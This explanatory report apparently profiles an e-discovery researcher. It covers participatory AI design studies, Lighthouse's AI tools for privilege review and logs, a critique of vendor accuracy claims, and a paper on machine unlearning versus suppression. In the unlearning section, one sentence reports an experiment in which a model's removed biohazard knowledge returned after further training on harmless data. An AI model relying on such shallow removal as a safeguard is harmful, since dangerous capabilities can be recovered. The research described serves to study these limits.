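The 2023 survey contained little about commercial development. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) examined it through a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten. Of those surveyed, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11% had involved such people. Companies mostly brought outsiders in to test prototypes or usability, and no interviewee described setting a system's objectives together with the people it would affect. Most survey respondents came from a paid research panel, so the sample was not representative, but the pattern closely resembles the one in the academic papers.

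Researchers still disagree about when people get involved. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, who want to revive the Scandinavian tradition, write in *Participatory AI* (2025) that most participation comes after developers have made the core decisions. In *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (2026), Lupetti, Zaga and Cila found that 18 of 26 papers on participation and social justice concentrated on defining the problem, an early stage. The difference probably lies in the choice of papers. Many of the 26 offered theories, methods or imagined futures instead of a working system, and it is easier to involve people early when nobody has to build anything afterward. Even in this group, ten papers described people mainly as sources of information, while five attempted or recommended equal partnerships.

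*Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) applies the four modes to research that imagines future technologies, and classes 21 of 59 works as consultation and 17 as collaboration. These results appear to show more participation than the 2023 results, but the two papers define the modes differently. Discussing options that someone else has defined counts as "consult" in the 2025 paper and as "include" in the original, so researchers can evidently draw the boundary between the two lowest modes in different places.

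*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) builds the modes into a toolkit for companies preparing for the European Union's AI law. The toolkit takes developers from consultation through inclusion to collaboration but leaves out ownership. This fits the view that ownership does not suit every project, but it also means a company could complete the exercise without considering ownership.

### Models meant for everyone

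Most of the 80 projects involved systems with a particular job, such as a classroom robot or a tool for social workers. Many developers now start from a large general-purpose model, and *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) explains why this makes participation harder. Such a model has no single setting or community of users. It is usually controlled by a large technology company that has no special duty to any of the groups the model will affect. In the benefits example, claimants might gain a say over the county's software but still have no influence over the model it is built on.

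According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, which describes the behavior it wants. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not. The survey asked about much more than the interface, unlike most of the 80 projects. But OpenAI wrote the document and decided which changes to adopt, so on Delgado's grid this is consultation about an important question. *The urban right to AI* (2026) warns that organizations can choose among a community's suggestions while keeping control of the agenda.

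A more modest approach is to let communities decide how to judge a model that they cannot redesign. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), community members helped write the criteria for assessing pictures of objects from their own cultures. They contributed knowledge that reference photographs would have missed and explained how they wanted to be represented. This required detailed live sessions, and the researchers do not know how much of that depth would be lost in a less intensive version for many more communities.

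### Better records or more power?

One proposed remedy for token participation is to track what participation achieves. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger in which an organization would record who took part and whether their contribution changed anything. The paper warns that organizations might concentrate on filling in the fields, so it also calls for independent oversight.

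Pandey and Saxena doubt that better records can solve the problem. They call the 2023 paper the most comprehensive survey of the field but argue that it and similar work describe participants' lack of power without explaining why it persists. They think it persists because agencies set the categories for recording public input before they meet anyone. Concerns about data security fit these categories, but demands not to build the system often don't, so the strongest objections are left out of the record, and more detailed forms would only filter them out more efficiently.

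They also criticize much of this literature, including the 2023 survey, for assuming that governments are equally accountable to everyone. This is a little harsh on Delgado and his co-authors, who repeatedly warn that participation can reinforce existing power. But the criticism does point to a gap in their grid, which shows who makes a decision but not who could enforce it.

Pandey and Saxena's third case, Oakland, California, shows why enforcement matters. By law, the city council may not approve new surveillance technology until it has considered the advice of a citizens' privacy commission, which is independent of the police, and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. Even so, the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of failing to provide documents the commission had requested.

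Pandey and Saxena say that one public system made truly accountable by good co-design alone, without outside legal authority, would disprove their argument. They found no such system in the research they reviewed. The Legal Track would not be a counterexample, because judges and existing rules of evidence supplied the outside authority.

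## What has he built and argued since moving to Lighthouse?

At Lighthouse, Delgado has mainly built tools that help lawyers find the documents they may withhold from an opponent and explain why. He has also argued that an AI system's users should help design it, and that cautious company policies should not block tools that already work. In a paper on machine unlearning, he and 36 co-authors warn courts and regulators that nobody can neatly delete a piece of information from an AI model.

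### Writing privilege logs with AI

A party to a lawsuit may withhold privileged documents, such as an email in which a manager asks the company's lawyer for advice. It must usually give the other side a privilege log, a list that describes each withheld document and the reason for withholding it. An entry might read "email from sales manager to in-house counsel requesting legal advice about a supplier contract". Each entry must include enough detail for the opponent to judge the privilege claim without revealing the advice. Some logs run to more than 100,000 entries, and law firms often use contract attorneys, who work project by project, to write them.

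Lighthouse credits Delgado with leading the early 2023 launch of the "industry's first operational generative AI solution" for privilege logs. The tool analyzes each withheld document and drafts its log entry. In *What Working on a 200,000-Line Privilege Log Taught Me About Generative AI*, Boone (2025) describes how colleagues in Delgado's group used the technology on a log that a client needed urgently to complete a deal. Regulators had warned that they would not accept generic descriptions. The group wrote a prompt for the case, ran it on a sample of documents and sent the results to the client's outside lawyers. It revised the prompt in response to their comments until they were satisfied, then ran it on all the privileged documents, so the lawyers wrote none of the 200,000 entries by hand.

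In January 2024 Lighthouse launched a broader product, AI Privilege Review, which it now sells as IQ Priv. The product adds a TAR-style classifier that estimates how likely each document is to be privileged. Lighthouse developed it with the international law firm Cleary Gottlieb. According to the firm's *Cleary and Lighthouse Win “Best Provider Collaboration” at American Lawyer Industry Awards* (2024), they developed a large language model (an AI model trained on vast amounts of text) to identify privileged documents and used a separate generative model to draft the log.

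The classifier is useful because search terms flag too many documents. An email can mention a lawyer without asking for or giving legal advice. In *From Data to Decisions, AI is Improving Accuracy for eDiscovery*, Delgado (2024) describes a government investigation of a healthcare company in which search terms marked 250,000 documents as potentially privileged. The classifier rated 145,000 of them as unlikely to be privileged. Lawyers checked a sample, agreed with the ratings and dropped all 145,000 from privilege review.

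### How good are the tools?

Most of the evidence comes from Lighthouse itself. Lighthouse (2024) called its product the "industry's first AI-powered privilege review", but Delgado wrote four months later that the company had used AI in privilege review since 2019, so the claim makes sense only for the new combination of tools. In the same announcement, Lighthouse said the classifier was up to 6.6 times more accurate than search terms, but didn't specify whether this meant precision, recall or something else. Lighthouse's *Reducing Privilege Review with IQ Priv* attributes the figure to a single case.

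Another claim is that AI-written log entries are 12% more accurate than those of contract reviewers. Delgado explains that a partner law firm ran documents from a real case through the tool and compared the results with the original logs. He does not report how many entries the lawyers compared, how they scored them, or whether they knew which ones the AI had written. In a live case, reviewers left half the AI's entries unchanged and edited the rest slightly. This is encouraging, but reviewers with an urgent deadline may leave mistakes uncorrected.

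Lighthouse and Cleary both point out that nobody challenged their logs. The Federal Trade Commission accepted one with 200,000 entries, and an opposing party accepted another with 80,000. This mainly shows that the entries looked adequate, because the recipient of a privilege log can't see the documents and may have no way to notice that a description is wrong.

In *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter reports that a rival product, Relativity's aiR for Privilege, saved about 75% of the estimated cost of having contract attorneys read every document in an antitrust case. A lawyer first had to spend nearly two weeks working out which people and firms in about 500,000 documents were on the client's side, because sharing legal advice with an outsider can end its protection. By design, the tool marked too many documents as privileged, so people still had to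 check its decisions. The saving is the firm's own estimate from one case, and the firm warns that the tool may not pay off on very large or very small collections.

Practitioners also see different risks in the two halves of Lighthouse's product. ComplexDiscovery's *Defensible by Design* (2026) reports on a panel, sponsored by an e-discovery vendor, where in-house and law-firm speakers called drafting log entries a low-risk use of AI. They considered deciding what is privileged much riskier and wanted statistical checks and human oversight. They also recommended getting a court order that lets a party take back privileged documents it has handed over, without having to prove the disclosure was a mistake.

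In *AI in Action* (Delgado and Brown, 2025), Delgado draws a similar line between predictive and generative AI. He says that generative AI is "not optimized to be a classification engine" and recommends predictive models for sorting documents and generative ones for writing about them. He describes an antitrust review in which a predictive model reached 76% recall and over 85% precision after people had reviewed just over 4,000 documents. His advice looks less secure now than it did in 2025. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a generative tool made the final decisions on relevance, with people checking samples. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues point out in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (2026) that neither the plaintiffs nor the judge questioned whether this was permissible. In a 2026 reanalysis, Cormack and Grossman also found a generative tool roughly comparable to older machine learning.

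### Alignment, governance and cost

When Lighthouse promoted him in 2024, Delgado said that AI alignment "isn't some abstract computational process but a social design-focused process". In his view, developers align a system with human values by including "the relevant humans" at key moments of design, from the start. AI researchers usually use "alignment" for the problem of making a model behave as its developers or users intend, often by training it further. Delgado uses it for the question of who decides what the system should do. Both matter, because a model could still invent a detail in a log entry even if lawyers had helped to define what a good entry is.

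His views on governance are more commercial. In September 2025 he and two Lighthouse colleagues published *An Open Letter to AI Governance Committees* (Delgado, Sobylak and Troyer, 2025), addressed to the groups that set companies' rules on AI. They argue that the biggest risk for legal teams is rules that stall responsible use of AI, rather than negligent use. They think many policies focus on hallucination, a chatbot's tendency to make things up, and then restrict document classifiers for the same reason. They propose setting tiers of rules according to the risk of each use, making allowance for tools that legal teams have governed for years, and writing playbooks that define who does what, including when a model disagrees with a person.

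The tiers are sensible, but Delgado and colleagues describe no stalled projects to support their claim about the biggest risk, and their employer sells the tools that such rules would restrict. They are right that a classifier cannot hallucinate the way a chatbot can, but it can still mark a privileged memo as safe to hand over, which could do more damage than an invented sentence that a reviewer catches.

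In *Is AI Too Expensive?* (2025), Delgado asks whether buyers hold AI to a higher standard than people. Setting up an AI tool costs money, but so does training a large team of reviewers, and human mistakes are expensive too. He accepts that the answer may vary from case to case. In one example, a law firm saved more than 400 hours of attorney time and $25,000 in contract reviewers' fees. He doesn't say what the AI cost, so readers can't tell whether it was worth the money.

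Delgado also discussed trust in AI on the company's podcast. In its summary of the episode, *The AI Trust Test in eDiscovery*, Lighthouse recommends "skepticism of hype" and asks buyers to consider whether they can trust a tool's output and whether their data is secure. Lighthouse's claims to be first and most accurate deserve the same skepticism.

### Does his practice meet his own standard?

Lighthouse says Delgado's academic ideal is for stakeholders to take part from when the problem is defined and to help shape the system's scope, structure and governance. The published accounts of his products are short, so any comparison of the products with that ideal is an inference.

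The work with Cleary probably comes closest to participatory design. Both sides say they developed the product together, which would count as collaboration, one of Delgado's four modes of participation, although neither says who chose the problem. The lawyers on the 200,000-entry log had a smaller role. They could send the prompt back for revision, but Boone's group had designed the process. In both cases the participants were clients who could take their business elsewhere, which gives them more power than most participants in the 80 projects Delgado surveyed.

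These accounts do not mention other people with a stake in privilege review as designers. Opposing parties rely on the log to decide which documents to fight for, and they would probably want fuller descriptions. Lighthouse has good reason not to show them the privileged documents, but it could ask lawyers who often receive logs what makes an entry useful. The TREC Legal Track used a similar solution, with lawyers playing opposing counsel.

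Courts give opponents only a limited view of such systems afterward. According to Berman and colleagues, the judge in the LinkedIn case refused to let the plaintiffs audit the company's AI review. Two days later, another order in the same district required Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of training documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant. Both orders concerned review for relevance, not for privilege.

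The employees and others named in the documents have no visible role either, though a log may record that they asked a lawyer for advice. Contract reviewers appear mainly as a benchmark for the AI to beat, a cost to cut, or people who check its output. They would be the easiest group to include because they already read the documents and know where log entries often go wrong. At Lighthouse, "participatory" seems to mean designing with clients, not with the workers whose jobs the tools may change.

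### Removal and suppression

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) deals with a different problem, how to remove unwanted information from an AI model. The group, which includes computer scientists, legal scholars and policy researchers, first posted the paper in December 2024, and a version appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. Delgado is listed under Lighthouse and is not among the eight marked as first authors, so the argument is the group's rather than his in particular.

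Interest in machine unlearning grew out of European privacy law, which gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Researchers asked what this meant for models already trained on that data. A database record is simple to erase because it has a known location, but training spreads each example's influence across a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so nobody can pick out one person's contribution and delete it.

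Removing data therefore usually means deleting it from the training set and training a new model. Researchers call this the "gold standard", but it is often far too expensive for today's largest models. Some cheaper methods organize training so that developers repeat only part of it, but developers must plan for this before training the original model. Others adjust the existing parameters and come with a mathematical proof that, under certain assumptions, the result resembles a retrained model. Few of these methods work for generative AI.

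Developers use suppression to try to keep unwanted content out of a model's output. They can train the model further to avoid the content, or add a filter that blocks certain answers. This usually takes fewer resources, but the information may still be in the model. Bogen and colleagues think suppression has little to do with unlearning and is closer to alignment, by which they mean the kind of computational technique that Delgado played down in his 2024 statement.

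### Five mismatches

The paper identifies five ways in which these methods fall short of what people want from them:

1. Suppression does not replace removal. If a law requires a company to take someone's data out of a model, a filter that hides the data would probably not comply.
2. Removal does not guarantee suppression. A model retrained without a particular phone number could still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.
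3. A model is not the same as its outputs. Someone could type in public facts about a person whose data is gone, and the model could infer the person's health from what it learned about similar people.
4. Outputs are not the same as their uses. An explanation of one chemical reaction may be harmless to most readers but supply the missing step for someone making a poison.
5. Unlearning can have side effects. Removing one set of facts may change the model's answers about others that seem unrelated.

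The same problems affect attempts to make models safer by removing dangerous knowledge. A model could work out formulas for toxic molecules from high school chemistry, and removing all of high school chemistry would make it much less useful. Users can also supply the missing information in a prompt. In one experiment the paper cites, a model that had unlearned how to answer questions about biological hazards regained the ability after researchers trained it further on unrelated, harmless material.

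### Mickey Mouse and copyright

CommonCanvas, a model that generates pictures from text, shows how hard it is to decide what to remove. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licenses, which let others reuse a work under stated conditions. The model can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse when someone enters his name, because the training set included people's own photographs in which he appears, such as visitors' pictures from Disney World.

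The model's training data therefore included Mickey Mouse. A developer could remove the photographs too, but would then have to consider costumes, toys and perhaps other cartoon mice. Any removal broad enough to get the character out of the data would also take out a lot of lawful material.

Suppression has its own difficulties. In US copyright law, whether a picture infringes depends partly on whether it is "substantially similar" to the original's creative expression, and no formula can settle that for every work. A filter that blocks Spiderman also has to recognize him, so the system still contains information about him even if the image model does not. The filter may also block parodies, which fair use can protect.

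Companies may also want to use retraining as evidence. Suppose an artist says that a model copied a painting, and the company trains a new model without it. If the new model produces a similar picture, the company could argue that the painting was not the cause. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because copies of the painting, or works based on it, may remain in the training data. A different picture would not prove the artist's claim either, because two models trained on the same data can produce different results by chance.

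A court order to unlearn a work therefore cannot guarantee that the model's output will never infringe again. Judges would also need to consider how much lawful output the order might block.

### Requests to delete personal data

How to meet a deletion request depends on the complaint. If a company used someone's data without consent, removing the data and retraining may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about the person from other people's lawfully used data. Someone worried about what the model might reveal will probably need suppression as well.

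Removal is hard to define here too. If a person asks a company to delete their pictures, the company must decide whether that includes family photographs or a street scene with the person in the background. It also has to find them all, using software that makes mistakes. California's privacy law generally gives businesses 45 days to respond, extendable to 90, which leaves little time to retrain a large model. How Europe's right to erasure applies to trained models is still in dispute.

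The two methods can also conflict, because a filter may need to keep a copy of the private information to block it. There is some legal precedent for accepting suppression alone. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that Google should hide certain search results about a person from users in the EU, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying information.

### What the authors recommend

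Bogen and colleagues see unlearning as one tool among several, alongside licenses and acceptable-use rules. They want researchers to test each method against the requirements of a specific law instead of claiming that it solves "privacy" or "copyright" in general. They suggest that suppression may deserve more research than removal, since many people care mainly about what a model produces. They also urge policymakers to consider the whole system, including its filters. This is harder with models that anyone can download, because each developer who uses one has to add safeguards.

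They advise judges and regulators to ask whether a company made reasonable efforts, not whether it achieved perfect results. This resembles how US courts treat document review, where a party can meet its duty without finding every relevant document. But it is harder to say when an effort was good enough with a generative model, because lawyers can sample the documents that a search rejected, while a model has no finite list of possible outputs to sample from.

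The authors also predict that technical solutions for unlearning are unlikely to improve significantly soon. The field is moving fast, so this could prove wrong. Their distinction between removal and suppression is less likely to become outdated, because even if training data could be removed easily and perfectly, a model could still infer something similar from the data that remained.
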